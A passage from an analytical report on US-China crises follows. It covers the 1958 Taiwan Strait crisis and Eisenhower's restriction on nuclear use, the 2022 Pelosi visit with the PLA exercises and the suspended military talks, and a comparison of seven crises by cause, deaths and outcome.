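The escorts fit the standard advice to escalate slowly and respond in kind, but very few supplies reached the garrison until late September, when the Nationalists improved their landings and air drops. Until then, American officials faced an unpleasant choice between taking American ships all the way to the beach, letting Chiang bomb the guns, and giving up the islands in negotiations. On 25 September they concluded that they could break the blockade without escalating further.

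### What commanders planned and what Eisenhower allowed

RAND issued Halperin's 63-page summary in January 1966 and his full, top-secret 691-page history that December. The government later released most of the history but removed passages about nuclear weapons. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, had secretly copied the complete history around the time he copied the Pentagon Papers, the classified history of the Vietnam War that he leaked in 1971. He put the complete Halperin history on his website in 2017 and drew the New York Times's attention to it in 2021 (National Security Archive, 2021). His web page, *The 1958 Taiwan Strait Crisis*, also includes his 1963 notes on the crisis.

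Before the bombardment, American commanders in the Pacific planned to use nuclear weapons against anything more than very light Chinese probing. Halperin told the National Security Archive that their forces were trained and equipped only for nuclear war, and that officials called ordinary explosives "obsolete iron bombs". In mid-August, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the air force put five B-47 bombers on alert on Guam to attack Chinese airfields with nuclear weapons if necessary. There was no plan for fighting without nuclear weapons, so in late August Pacific Command had to ask its subordinates to write one as an annex to the existing plan.

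The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended much the same in their paper for the 25 August meeting. They accepted that American forces might have to start with conventional weapons for political reasons, but wrote that atomic strikes on the mainland would eventually be necessary to stop a Chinese attack quickly. Halperin's longer history, *1958 Taiwan Straits Crisis*, reports that American officials in Hawaii and Taiwan objected even to a conventional start.

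The passages that Ellsberg publicised are blunter. General Laurence Kuter, the air force commander in the Pacific, wanted to begin with atomic attacks on Chinese airfields. He saw some merit in limiting the war to those bases if that would forestall a decision to use only conventional bombs. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that if the first strikes failed, the United States would have to hit targets as far north as Shanghai. He expected nuclear retaliation against Taiwan and possibly Okinawa, and argued that the United States would have to accept this if it wanted to defend the islands. The historian Odd Arne Westad reviewed these pages for a New York Times report, reprinted by the History News Network, and said they showed that the United States had come closer to using nuclear weapons than he had thought.

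Eisenhower authorised much less. On 6 September he allowed the Joint Chiefs to use conventional forces against a major assault on the islands, but required them to get his permission before using nuclear weapons. He never gave that permission, and he never had to decide whether to, because no such assault came.

Eisenhower's restriction was weaker than it sounds. According to Halperin's interview, the Joint Chiefs kept reminding the president that American forces could fight for only a few hours without nuclear weapons. If Chinese troops had landed on Jinmen and Eisenhower had ordered his forces to repel them, he would probably have received a request for atomic strikes the same day. American forces would have been losing by then, and he would have had little time to consider alternatives.

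It is uncertain whether Eisenhower would have agreed. Halperin writes that what Eisenhower said and signed "left little doubt" among other officials that he was prepared to. But he had seemed just as ready in March 1955, and then chose to wait. He and his advisers also believed in 1958 that the Soviet Union would back China if American nuclear weapons hit the mainland, which gave him a strong reason to refuse.

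Chinese leaders considered the same danger and reached a different conclusion. In early September Zhou told Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, that if the Americans used small nuclear weapons on China, Moscow should issue a stern warning but stay out of the war, and that it should strike back only if they used large ones. Khrushchev disagreed, and on 7 September he warned Eisenhower that an attack on China would be an attack on the Soviet Union. Three weeks later his party told Beijing that Moscow could not stand aside.

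Mao did not tell Khrushchev about the bombardment in advance, although Khrushchev was in Beijing three weeks before it began. Halperin had assumed in 1966 that the two men almost certainly discussed it. The Soviet threat that helped make the crisis dangerous therefore came from an ally that Mao had not warned.

### Warsaw and the October pause

Jacob Beam, the US ambassador to Poland, met Wang Bingnan, his Chinese counterpart, in Warsaw on 15 September. Beam pressed for a ceasefire, and Wang demanded that the United States leave the Taiwan area. They made no progress on either issue at that meeting or the ones that followed.

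Mao did not expect a quick agreement and used the talks to learn what the Americans wanted. Two days before the first meeting, he advised Zhou not to reveal China's full position for up to a week. By the end of the month he had concluded that Washington would certainly defend Taiwan but was unsure about Jinmen. Zhou also found the talks useful because, while they continued, it was harder for other governments to take the matter to the United Nations, where Beijing had no seat.

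Dulles gave a clearer sign at a press conference on 30 September. He called it unwise for Chiang to keep so many troops on the islands, and said American policy was flexible if the situation changed. Zhou took this to mean that Washington would get the Nationalists off Jinmen and Mazu if China stopped shooting. Beijing had wanted the islands since at least 1954, but Zhou thought it would have to concede too much in return. China would have had to give up force against Taiwan itself, and the loss of Chiang's last footholds near the coast would have made a permanent separation more likely. Zhou and Mao called this the "two Chinas" plan.

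At meetings on 3 and 4 October, according to Wu Lengxi, the leadership decided to leave the islands to Chiang. On 6 October Beijing broadcast a message to Taiwan, which Mao had written but issued in Peng's name. It announced that the guns would stop for a week, provided American ships stopped escorting convoys. The day before, Mao had ordered the gunners to hold their fire for two days, even if the Nationalists bombed them or American escorts appeared. This would have made it hard for a Nationalist commander to restart the battle on the first day.

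The escorts stopped, and on 13 October Beijing extended the pause by two weeks, but the shelling resumed on 20 October, the day before Dulles arrived in Taipei. Beijing said that an American ship had entered its waters, but the timing suggests that it also wanted to disrupt his visit. The orders again exempted American ships from the shelling, along with villages and barracks.

On 25 October Peng announced that Chinese guns would not fire on Jinmen's airfield, beaches or wharves on even-numbered days, as long as there were no American escorts. A few days later Mao privately extended the even-day pause to all targets on all fronts, so that Chiang's soldiers could get "some sunshine" and stay where they were. His plans for the odd days were also partly political. He proposed firing at least 10,000 shells on 3 November, the day before the American congressional elections, to help the Democrats,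 and drafted a broadcast warning the islanders to stay indoors that day.

Chiang resented how readily the Americans had given up the escorts. Dulles then persuaded him to publicly renounce force as his means of returning to the mainland, and to withdraw a small part of the Jinmen garrison in return for heavier weapons. Halperin judges that this made it harder for Chiang to draw the United States into a war.

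### What Mao wanted

Mao gave different reasons for the bombardment at different times. Wu Lengxi recalls that on the evening of 23 August, Mao spoke of helping the Arabs by distracting the Americans from the Middle East, and of punishing the Nationalists for raiding the coast. Two days later, Mao said the main purpose was to test whether the United States would fight for Jinmen and Mazu, which the 1954 defence treaty did not clearly cover.

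The orders he gave before the shelling fit the second explanation best. On 20 August he suggested that the Nationalists might withdraw after a period of bombardment, and that the PLA could then decide whether to land. He could then gain the islands with few losses if the Americans let him, and stop if they did not. Zhou partly confirmed this on 5 October, telling a Soviet diplomat that China had originally planned to recover the offshore islands first and Taiwan later. The Middle East seems to have affected the timing more than the aim, since the PLA had been considering moving its air force to the coast opposite Taiwan since December 1957.

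Another explanation is that Mao wanted a crisis to mobilise people at home as he launched the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to transform the economy through mass labour and rural communes. Al Majalla's *The Second Taiwan Strait Crisis, Mao and the Middle East* follows the historian Chen Jian in arguing that he needed to rouse the public for the campaign's most radical part, the communes. Mao's speeches to officials that September support this. He said that tension could "mobilize the backward people" and that perhaps 300 million would join rallies over Taiwan. He also predicted huge increases in steel production and called for militias in every commune.

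But for the first two weeks the Chinese press barely mentioned the crisis. Mao had told Wu Lengxi to publish nothing about the bombardment until he had seen how other countries reacted, and the People's Daily gave it prominence only around 6 September. That delay is odd if he started the shelling mainly to rouse the public. He also admitted on 5 September that he had not expected the world to be so shocked. Mobilisation was probably one of the benefits he hoped for in August, and it became more important once he saw how much attention the crisis attracted.

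Mao's wish to keep Chiang on the islands came later still. On 8 September he called Jinmen a noose around America's neck, but he also said that the Americans could escape it by getting the garrison to leave. By early October he wanted the garrison to stay, arguing that the islands kept the Nationalists in contact with the mainland and let him create tension whenever it suited him. The policy was sensible, and also convenient for a leader who had failed to take Jinmen. Halperin suspected at the time of his study that Beijing had started to play down its interest in the islands to save face. The Chinese documents show that the argument was more than propaganda, since Mao and Zhou made it privately to each other and to Moscow, but they don't show that Mao had it in mind when the shelling began.

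*Mao Zedong and the Taiwan Strait Crises* finds that Mao acted cautiously towards the United States. All these accounts are compatible with that finding, and the firing orders support it. But while Mao was careful about American ships, he was much less careful about what might follow if the blockade worked.

### How the danger ended

Halperin told the National Security Archive that only Beijing's decision to reduce the shelling and not invade had prevented a nuclear war. That claim is too strong if it means that Mao called off an attack at the last moment. On 4 September, before the first convoy sailed, Mao told colleagues that the next step was more pressure, not an immediate landing. But he kept the option to land if circumstances allowed, and the American plans were most dangerous in the event of a landing.

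The tacit limits kept an escort operation under fire from turning into a naval battle during the month when Mao was still deciding what he wanted. They could not have ended the crisis, because China could observe all of them and still keep starving the garrison. If the Nationalists had not learned to land supplies by late September, Washington would still have faced a choice between giving way and attacking the mainland, despite China's restraint towards American ships. The improved supply runs deserve more credit than they usually get, because they removed the pressure to make that choice about ten days before Mao announced his pause.

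The Warsaw talks had the least direct effect on the outcome. Beijing announced the pause and the even-day rule on its own, without an agreement between the ambassadors. But the talks helped Mao see that he could get the islands only by conceding something about Taiwan, which made leaving them alone look better. He could probably have worked this out from Dulles's press conference, but the offer was harder to dismiss as a slip once an ambassador had repeated it in private.

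Mao's choice ended the immediate danger after American resistance and Nationalist seamanship had made the alternative unattractive. He could make it quietly because he had never publicly promised to take Jinmen. The PLA kept shelling the island on odd-numbered days, in later years mostly with propaganda leaflets, until 1 January 1979, the day the United States recognised Beijing.

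## Taiwan, August 2022: the Pelosi visit and the suspended military talks

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei late on 2 August 2022 and left the next evening. No Speaker had visited Taiwan since Newt Gingrich in 1997. China responded by firing missiles and rehearsing a blockade. It also cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States, including one meant to prevent accidents at sea and in the air.

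*The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the signals the two governments sent each other. It is a joint study by the United States Institute of Peace and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government. The two teams agreed on a timeline from April to August 2022. Each then showed it to a dozen or more officials and analysts in its own country and asked which events had been signals and whether they had worked. The interviewees spoke anonymously and with hindsight, so their answers are better evidence of how each side now explains the episode than of what its leaders thought at the time.

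### Four months of warnings

A Japanese broadcaster reported on 6 April that Pelosi was about to visit Taiwan. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the idea a "malicious provocation" and promised a firm response. Pelosi then tested positive for COVID-19 and postponed the trip. On 19 July the Financial Times reported that she would go in August, and over the next week the Chinese foreign and defence ministries said that Washington "must not arrange" the visit.

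President Joe Biden told reporters on 20 July that the military thought the trip was "not a good idea right now" and that he did not know its status. Several American interviewees found this hard to believe. Some thought Beijing might have taken his remarks as reassurance that the administration was keeping its distance from Pelosi. Chinese interviewees cited them as evidence that American signals were muddled.

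Biden and Xi Jinping spoke on 28 July. Xi warned that those who play with fire "will perish by it", and Biden said that American policy on Taiwan had not changed. Some of the Chinese interviewees thought Xi would have agreed to the call only if both sides had already settled that Pelosi would not go. Others thought both leaders expected the visit and wanted to limit the damage. Some of the Americans thought Biden had made it clear that he would not stop her, while others thought Xi's side came away believing he would. The two presidents had used the kind of direct channel that is usually recommended, five days before the visit, and experts in both countries were still unsure what the call had conveyed.

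The next day Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, tweeted that if American fighters escorted Pelosi's plane, the PLA could fire warning shots and, if those failed, shoot the aircraft down. The US military took precautions. Interviewees in both countries still disagree about whether Hu was speaking for anyone in power. One American believed officials had given Hu a message to put in his own words and he had exaggerated it. When Taiwan's vice president stopped in New York a year later, Hu kept quiet, and some of the Americans suspected Beijing had told him to.

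On 31 July Pelosi's office published an itinerary for her Asia trip that did not mention Taiwan. On 1 August John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said the visit would follow precedent and that Beijing had no reason to turn it into a crisis.

### Could Biden have stopped her?

The administration explained that Congress is independent and that the president could not order the Speaker to stay home. Many American interviewees concluded that Beijing did not understand this and thought Congress was like China's own legislature, which does what the leadership wants. One interviewee suspected Beijing of "willful ignorance".

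The Chinese researchers reject both ideas. They point out that American presidents routinely lobby Congress, and that President Clinton personally lobbied undecided members before the vote on permanent normal trade relations with China. They add that if Beijing had not protested repeatedly to the White House, the administration might have thought China did not much mind.

Both sides were partly right. Biden had no authority to forbid the trip, but he could have asked Pelosi not to go. American interviewees thought he was unwilling to, because she was determined and he needed her help with his domestic programme. Some former American officials had told Chinese contacts that Biden could speak to her directly, which may have encouraged Beijing to keep pressing. Pelosi also flew in a US Air Force aircraft, which probably made it harder to persuade Beijing that the executive branch was not involved.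 Chinese officials had heard a similar explanation in 1995, over Lee Teng-hui's visa.

The American researchers suspect that much of the Chinese protest was a performance for Xi and the Chinese public, a few months before a Communist Party congress. Their Chinese colleagues object to the word "performance". As several of the Americans noticed, the speed of the military response suggests that Beijing had prepared for the visit to go ahead, though it could have done so while still hoping to prevent it.

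### The flight and the exercises

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington kept a daily record of the military activity. By 1 August the PLA had put its Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for operations against Taiwan, on high alert. It had also announced live-fire drills in the South China Sea, which Pelosi would normally have crossed on her way from Malaysia.

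Pelosi's aircraft took a long detour and approached Taiwan from the east, where American forces were waiting and Chinese fighters would have had to operate far from home at night. CSIS thinks it unlikely that China considered shooting the plane down, but possible that it wanted to send fighters to "escort" it. Even an escort would have been dangerous, as the 2001 collision had shown.

Within an hour of Pelosi's landing, the PLA announced operations around Taiwan. The live fire began on 4 August, after she had left. One American interviewee credited Beijing with keeping its aircraft away until her departure, but Taiwan's defence ministry had already counted dozens of Chinese aircraft in its air defence identification zone, an area much larger than Taiwan's own airspace in which it monitors approaching aircraft. Many of these aircraft had also crossed the median line, an informal boundary down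 the middle of the strait that the two air forces had largely respected for decades.

| Date (August 2022) | Chinese aircraft in Taiwan's air defence zone | Aircraft crossing the median line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | None reported |
| 3 | 27 | 22 |
| 4 | 22 | 22 |
| 5 | 49 | 49 |
| 6 | 20 | 14 |
| 7 | 22 | 14 |

In the first seven months of the year, the zone had seen an average of about three Chinese aircraft a day.

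China declared six exercise zones around the island, and reports soon emerged of a seventh to the east. On 4 August it fired ballistic missiles into several of them. Japan counted nine missiles, while China and Taiwan counted 11. Japan estimated that at least four flew over Taiwan, which no Chinese missile had done before. Taiwan's government played this down, noting that the missiles passed more than 100 km up, outside its airspace.

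Five missiles landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone, the waters where Japan claims the right to fish and drill. The Chinese interviewees all said this was not a deliberate signal, and several of the Americans agreed. One wondered whether the PLA officers who chose the targets had used an inaccurate map. China does not recognise Japan's zone there, so the officers may also not have cared whether missiles landed in it.

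CSIS judges that the exercises far exceeded those of 1995–96. The PLA fired ten missiles over the eight months of that crisis and about as many on a single day in 2022. It also practised joint operations by ships, aircraft and missile units on several sides of Taiwan, which it could hardly have attempted in 1996.

China also observed some limits. Up to 8 August, no Chinese aircraft entered the airspace of Taiwan's main island and no Chinese warship entered its territorial waters. Beijing banned imports of more than 100 Taiwanese food products but left the semiconductor trade alone, as *Taiwan* by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, notes. China depends on Taiwan far more for chips than for fruit.

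The PLA extended the exercises beyond the scheduled end on 7 August and declared them complete on 10 August.

### American restraint

On 4 August the White House announced that the aircraft carrier Ronald Reagan would stay near Taiwan to "monitor the situation", and that it was delaying a test of a Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missile to avoid raising tensions. Clinton had sent two carrier groups towards Taiwan in 1996, whereas Biden only kept a carrier in the region longer than planned, and it was back at its base in Japan by 18 August. The US Navy waited until the end of the month to send two cruisers through the strait.

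Washington meant the missile announcement as a signal, and it was public and quite specific. Even so, the Chinese interviewees did not recognize it as a signal until Americans told them at a track two meeting, an unofficial dialogue between scholars and former officials. Part of the difficulty is that a government gets little credit for holding back, because the other side may not have known or cared that it was going to act.

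Most of the American interviewees also missed a Chinese signal. On 10 August Beijing published a white paper on Taiwan that restated its preference for peaceful unification. Some Chinese interviewees saw this as reassurance to accompany the exercises, and others complained that it weakened the threat. Few of the Americans mentioned the paper, and one thought it hardened China's position. That reading was reasonable, since the paper dropped an earlier promise not to station troops on Taiwan after unification.

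The two countries also disagreed about whether other governments were helping. On 3 August the G7 foreign ministers said the visit did not justify "aggressive military activity". American interviewees thought such statements steadied the situation. The Chinese took them as evidence that Washington was organising its allies against China, and so as a reason to respond more strongly.

### The cancelled talks and the lines that stayed open

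On 5 August China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled three military contacts:

- talks between theatre commanders, the senior officers who run operations in a region;
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, an annual meeting between the two defence ministries;
- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, at which officers discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea and in the air.

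China also suspended climate talks and cooperation on counternarcotics, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal migrants.

The list did not include a hotline, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a report by the South China Morning Post, says that Beijing suspended the hotline after the visit. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because a hotline is useless if nobody answers it. American officials said that week that China's military leaders had not returned calls from Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

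The two countries' diplomats kept talking. China's foreign ministry summoned the US ambassador, Nicholas Burns, on the night Pelosi arrived, and the White House summoned his Chinese counterpart two days later. One American interviewee recalled private contacts in "almost daily rhythm" during the months the timeline covers. Chinese interviewees objected to Burns criticising China's conduct on CNN, saying he had plenty of other ways to reach them. Austin also met the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia that November.

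Contacts resumed at different speeds. Biden and Xi agreed in Bali in November 2022 to restart climate talks. But in February 2023, Wei refused to take Austin's call about a Chinese surveillance balloon that the United States had shot down. At a summit in California in November 2023, the two presidents agreed to restore military contacts and counternarcotics cooperation. The defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, and theatre commanders spoke by phone that September. The maritime safety meetings resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The two militaries therefore held no regular meetings about avoiding collisions for about 20 months, while Chinese ships and aircraft were unusually active around Taiwan.

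### Why Beijing withheld contact

Beijing may simply have wanted to punish Washington. The foreign ministry announced all eight measures as a response to the visit, and most had nothing to do with military risk. Chinese interviewees told Scobell and colleagues that Beijing has never accepted the American practice of dividing the relationship into areas of competition, cooperation and confrontation. They said Washington can't expect cooperation on other matters if it threatens what China considers its core interests. The United States has also used military contacts this way, as when Donald Rumsfeld cut off most exchanges after the 2001 collision.

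Another explanation is that Beijing distrusts crisis lines. If American commanders know they can phone someone when an encounter goes wrong, they may be willing to sail and fly closer to China. American officials report that Chinese counterparts have compared the lines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. According to this argument, China is safer if the Americans are somewhat afraid of an accident. Li Shangfu, Wei's successor, came close to making this argument in public in June 2023, when he said the way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters.

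If Beijing suspended the talks as a penalty, it should have restored them when relations improved, whereas if it thought the talks were dangerous, it should have avoided them in good times as well. China's behavior fits the penalty explanation much better. It had attended the maritime meetings for more than 20 years, stopped after a political insult and returned after a summit. In July 2024 it similarly halted talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

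The seat belt argument may still explain why military talks were among the first things Beijing gave up. It could also help to explain why, as UA.News reports, the two sides have made so little use of the hotline since agreeing to reopen it. After maritime talks in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese military said that communication helps to avoid miscalculation, but it also repeated its objection to American "close-in reconnaissance" (Anadolu, *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'*, 2026). Beijing seems to want both to hold safety talks and to get the Americans to leave.

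Chinese leaders probably chose not to answer the phone in August 2022. They had known about the visit since April and had a detailed response ready, so slow decision-making, which accounts for much of the silence in 2001, is a poor explanation here. This is a discouraging precedent for other crisis lines, including the one for AI incidents.

### A fourth Taiwan Strait crisis?

CSIS calls the episode the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis. The American interviewees disagreed about that label. Those who accepted it cited the missiles, the change in the status quo and the US government's treatment of the episode as a crisis. Others preferred "Pelosi scare" or "manufactured crisis". One said that, unlike in 1995–96, "the end game was written into the beginning".

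The sceptics have good evidence. Both governments had months to prepare. Pelosi's route avoided the PLA, and the PLA announced where it would hold its exercises. According to USCC, American officials saw no sign that China was about to attack Taiwan. Xi had little to gain from a war shortly before the party congress that was due to give him a third term.

The remaining danger was an accident. Some interviewees said that in the spring of 2022 it felt like watching two trains on a collision path, and that the risk looked small only afterwards. A Chinese missile could have failed over Taiwan, or a fighter could have hit a Taiwanese aircraft near the median line. Chinese drones also flew over or close to the offshore islands, where Taiwanese soldiers fired flares at them. If one of these encounters had killed someone, Beijing and Taipei would both have been under pressure to respond, at a time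 when the American and Chinese militaries had just lost some of their usual ways of talking to each other.

The episode fairly easily qualifies as a crisis under the broad definition, which includes severe damage to relations. It was most likely only a near crisis under Swaine's stricter terms, because neither government wanted a fight and each could see that the other was taking care to avoid one. This judgement relies partly on hindsight, but evidence from the time also supports it, such as the flight path, the postponed missile test and the distance the PLA kept from Taiwan's coast. August 2022 is well described as a planned show of force, though nobody could have planned for every way it might go wrong.

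### Did the visit create a new normal?

Several American interviewees thought that Beijing had used the visit to establish a "new normal" of Chinese forces operating closer to Taiwan. On 7 August a commentator on Chinese state television similarly predicted regular drills on Taiwan's side of the median line. Chinese interviewees disliked the phrase "new normal". They argued that China's actions depend on what Washington and Taipei do, and would become normal only if "collusion" between the two became normal.

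The evidence on the median line supports the Americans. Both air forces had respected the line for decades, but the PLA stopped doing so within a week. After it declared the exercises over, its aircraft crossed the line every day until at least 23 August, including on days when only a handful were flying, and the crossings have since become routine.

The total number of flights tells a more complicated story. In *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) use the Taiwanese defence ministry's figures to compare two periods. From May 2024 to December 2025, an average of 319 Chinese aircraft a month entered the air defence zone, which was 129 per cent more than the average from January 2022 to April 2024. Combining these figures with the earlier CSIS count gives rough averages for three periods:

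| Period | Aircraft entering the zone per month |
|---|---|
| January to July 2022 | About 90 |
| August 2022 to April 2024 | 150 to 160 |
| May 2024 to December 2025 | 319 |

Activity rose after Pelosi's visit, but it rose much more after May 2024, when William Lai, whom Beijing regards as a separatist, became Taiwan's president. The first increase was also unsteady. In January 2024 only 64 aircraft entered the zone, fewer than in an average month before the visit. Since May 2024 the monthly figure has never fallen below 209, so if "new normal" means a lasting high level of flights, it began after Lai took office.

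The PLA's naval presence around Taiwan also grew, from an average of 156 ships a month between August 2022 and April 2024 to 221 a month afterwards. The first period begins with the Pelosi exercises, so these figures don't measure the effect of the visit itself.

Much of what China did after Pelosi's visit might have happened without it. In October 2021, Taiwan counted 56 Chinese aircraft in its air defense identification zone in one day, a record that no day of the August 2022 exercises matched. USCC describes the exercises as "entirely consistent" with an older strategy of isolating Taiwan by gradually changing the status quo. The visit probably let Beijing take several steps at once that it would otherwise have taken more slowly.

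Large exercises have become more regular too. Dawn's *China launches war games around Taiwan as island vows to defend democracy* counts six major rounds from August 2022 to December 2025. Most followed something that had angered Beijing. The April 2023 round followed a meeting in California between Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, and Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy. The May and October 2024 rounds followed speeches by Lai. The December 2025 round, Justice Mission 2025, came 11 days after Washington announced an $11.1 billion arms package for Taiwan.

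Many observers expected Beijing to hold an exercise in October 2025, but Lai left out of his national day speech the claim that China and Taiwan are "not subordinate to each other", and no exercise followed. Lin and colleagues cite the omission as one of several likely reasons for Beijing's restraint, along with the Trump administration's caution towards Taiwan at the time. The episode gives some support to the Chinese interviewees, since the big exercises do seem to respond to what others say and do. But despite the change in Lai's speech, the daily flights continued that autumn at only slightly below the previous year's level.

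The Chinese interviewees also claim that the 2022 exercises worked as a deterrent, because McCarthy met Tsai in California instead of Taipei. The exercises may have been one reason for the choice of location, although Tsai's government reportedly preferred California as well. They did not stop other American politicians from visiting Taiwan. Senator Ed Markey led a delegation to Taipei on 14 August, four days after the exercises ended, and another senator and two state governors followed before the end of the month.

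Later exercises have gone further than those of 2022 in some ways and less far in others. Justice Mission 2025 covered a larger area than any previous named exercise, and some of its zones reached well into Taiwan's territorial waters. The PLA fired 27 rockets into the sea north of the port of Keelung, and the drills disrupted 857 international flights. But the PLA did not repeat the most provocative act of 2022, firing ballistic missiles over the island, and it kept its aircraft carriers away.

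In the autumn of 2026 the PLA sent out a large force unannounced. *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times) quotes an unnamed Taiwanese official who said that more than 100 Chinese naval and coast guard vessels had gathered in the region in early November, more than for Justice Mission. Beijing said the aircraft carrier involved was on a routine exercise. Two American think tanks, the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute, concluded on 6 November that the PLA was rehearsing the isolation of Taiwan and wanted to make such deployments look ordinary (their analysis is summarised in *中國罕見3戰區水面兵力協同行動*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網).

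Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, disagrees, arguing that the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise. She was writing on 23 November, after more of the deployment had taken place, and Taiwanese officials had an obvious interest in presenting it as one threat. CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026) had reported a similar view of China's activities that July. It cites analysts who thought the activities were not necessarily coordinated but that Beijing was making a wider range of operations routine. If Yang is right, the "new normal" is if anything better established, because the PLA can now have 100 vessels at sea in the region without a special occasion.

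The talks also continued this time. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, American and Chinese officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, while the ships were gathering, and maritime safety in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Shanghai talks. Better relations allowed these meetings, so they are weak evidence about whether Beijing would keep talking after another visit like Pelosi's.

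## What changes when all seven crises are counted

Six of the seven crises ended without a war between the United States and China, but they differed considerably in how dangerous they were and in their lasting effects. This table includes only the deaths of Americans and people from the People's Republic. It excludes Koreans and people on the Nationalist side, who made up most of the dead in some crises.

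| Case | What set it off | American and Chinese deaths | Nuclear threats | Contact | Length and ending | Lasting cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Deliberate: American advance past the 38th parallel | About 36,600 American; 198,000 Chinese by Beijing's count, perhaps twice that | Truman spoke of using the bomb after China attacked | Through India, and in public speeches | Three weeks from Zhou's warning to the first Chinese attack; war until July 1953 | Two decades of open hostility |
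| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 | Deliberate: Chinese shelling of Jinmen | 2 American advisers; PLA losses against the Nationalists | Public American threats in March 1955 | Public statements and third countries; ambassadors from August 1955 | About eight months; Zhou offered talks and the shelling died down | US treaty with Taiwan; another reason for a Chinese bomb |
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | Deliberate: Chinese bombardment of Jinmen | No known American deaths; uncertain PLA losses against the Nationalists | American hints and plans; a Soviet warning | Public statements; ambassadors in Warsaw | Six weeks to the first pause, which China declared on its own | Shelling on alternate days until 1979 |
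| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | Deliberate: Lee's visa, then Chinese missile firings | None | None in public | Embassies and envoys | Ten months with a lull; the PLA stood down after Taiwan's election | Faster Chinese military build-up |
| Belgrade, 1999 | Accident, though Beijing thought it deliberate | 3 Chinese | None | Ambassador; presidents after six days | About a week; American apologies | Lasting Chinese distrust |
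| EP-3, 2001 | Accident: collision near Hainan | 1 Chinese | None | Ambassador, after hours of silence | 11 days; the "very sorry" letter | Most military exchanges cut off |
| Taiwan, 2022 | Deliberate: Pelosi's visit, then Chinese exercises | None | None | Presidents beforehand, diplomats throughout; Chinese military leaders did not return calls | Nine days; the PLA ended its exercises | Loss of the median line; 20 months without maritime safety talks |

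### Accidents and deliberate challenges

Two of the crises, the Belgrade bombing and the EP-3 collision, began with accidents, and each ended within two weeks. Washington could offer an apology, or wording close enough to one, without giving up anything it wanted. The five deliberate challenges, which led to the only war and all the nuclear threats, were usually harder to end because one government had to abandon an aim or decide that it had made its point.

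Outside Korea, six people died in encounters with the other country's forces, and neither government retaliated with force. The dead were the two American advisers on Jinmen in 1954, the three Chinese journalists in Belgrade and the Chinese pilot in 2001. But all four deaths since 1979 were Chinese, and in both accidents the pressure to apologise fell on Washington. None of the seven cases shows how an American president would react to a Chinese mistake that killed Americans.

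The two accidents also do not show that accidents are safe. Beijing believed the Belgrade bombing was deliberate and still did not use force, which is reassuring, but the bombing happened far from China and threatened no territory that China claims. In *Avoiding the Abyss*, Swaine describes a simulation in which a Philippine coast guard vessel collided with a Chinese surveillance ship. The players escalated until China and the Philippines were fighting and the United States had joined. A simulation can't establish how likely that is, but it suggests that accidents become more dangerous when they involve a US ally and a disputed claim.

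### Peaceful endings and later costs

Six of the seven crises went fairly well if judged by their immediate outcomes, but they look worse over the following decade. Swaine argues that US–China crises can do serious harm without any fighting, and his best example is the 1995–96 crisis over Taiwan. Direct contact and a shared wish to avoid escalation helped to end it peacefully, and Washington could call it a success more easily than any of the others. But many Chinese concluded that Beijing must never again look weak over Taiwan, and this helped to make China a stronger opponent.

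The lasting damage from 2022 is also fairly clear. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Four Years Later* (2026), the PLA was already responding to pro-Taiwan political events by flying closer to the island, but between September 2020 and July 2022 it stayed on its own side of the median line. It gave up that restraint in August 2022 and has not returned to it.

Harms like these are harder to measure than deaths, because some of them, such as part of China's military build-up, would have happened without the crises. Some crises also had useful results. The first Taiwan Strait crisis led to the ambassadorial talks, and American officials took China's warnings over Vietnam seriously because they remembered Korea. Still, a government that judges a crisis only by whether it ended peacefully will miss much of the harm it did.

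### How often the crises led to war

The answer depends on which cases go into the count.

| Cases counted | Number of cases | Wars or direct conflicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three usual cases | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Korea and Swaine's three full-blown crises | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Swaine's 2024 list | 9 | 2 | 22% |

Counting four crises instead of seven raises the share that ended in war, because it leaves out Belgrade, the EP-3 and the Pelosi visit, three peaceful cases in which war was unlikely from the start.

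Swaine counts nine crises by adding the Vietnam War and a war scare in 2020, treating 1995 and 1996 as separate crises, and leaving out 2022. He says that two of the nine, Korea and Vietnam, led to direct military conflict, but he later writes that the United States averted a direct conflict with China over Vietnam because it had learned to respect Chinese warnings. The two statements are compatible if the first includes limited clashes, such as the air battle over Hainan in 1965, and the second refers to a ground war. If only wars count, the figure is one in nine. He also mentions a crisis in 2007–08 over two referendums in Taiwan and a naval confrontation in 2009, which would bring the total to 11.

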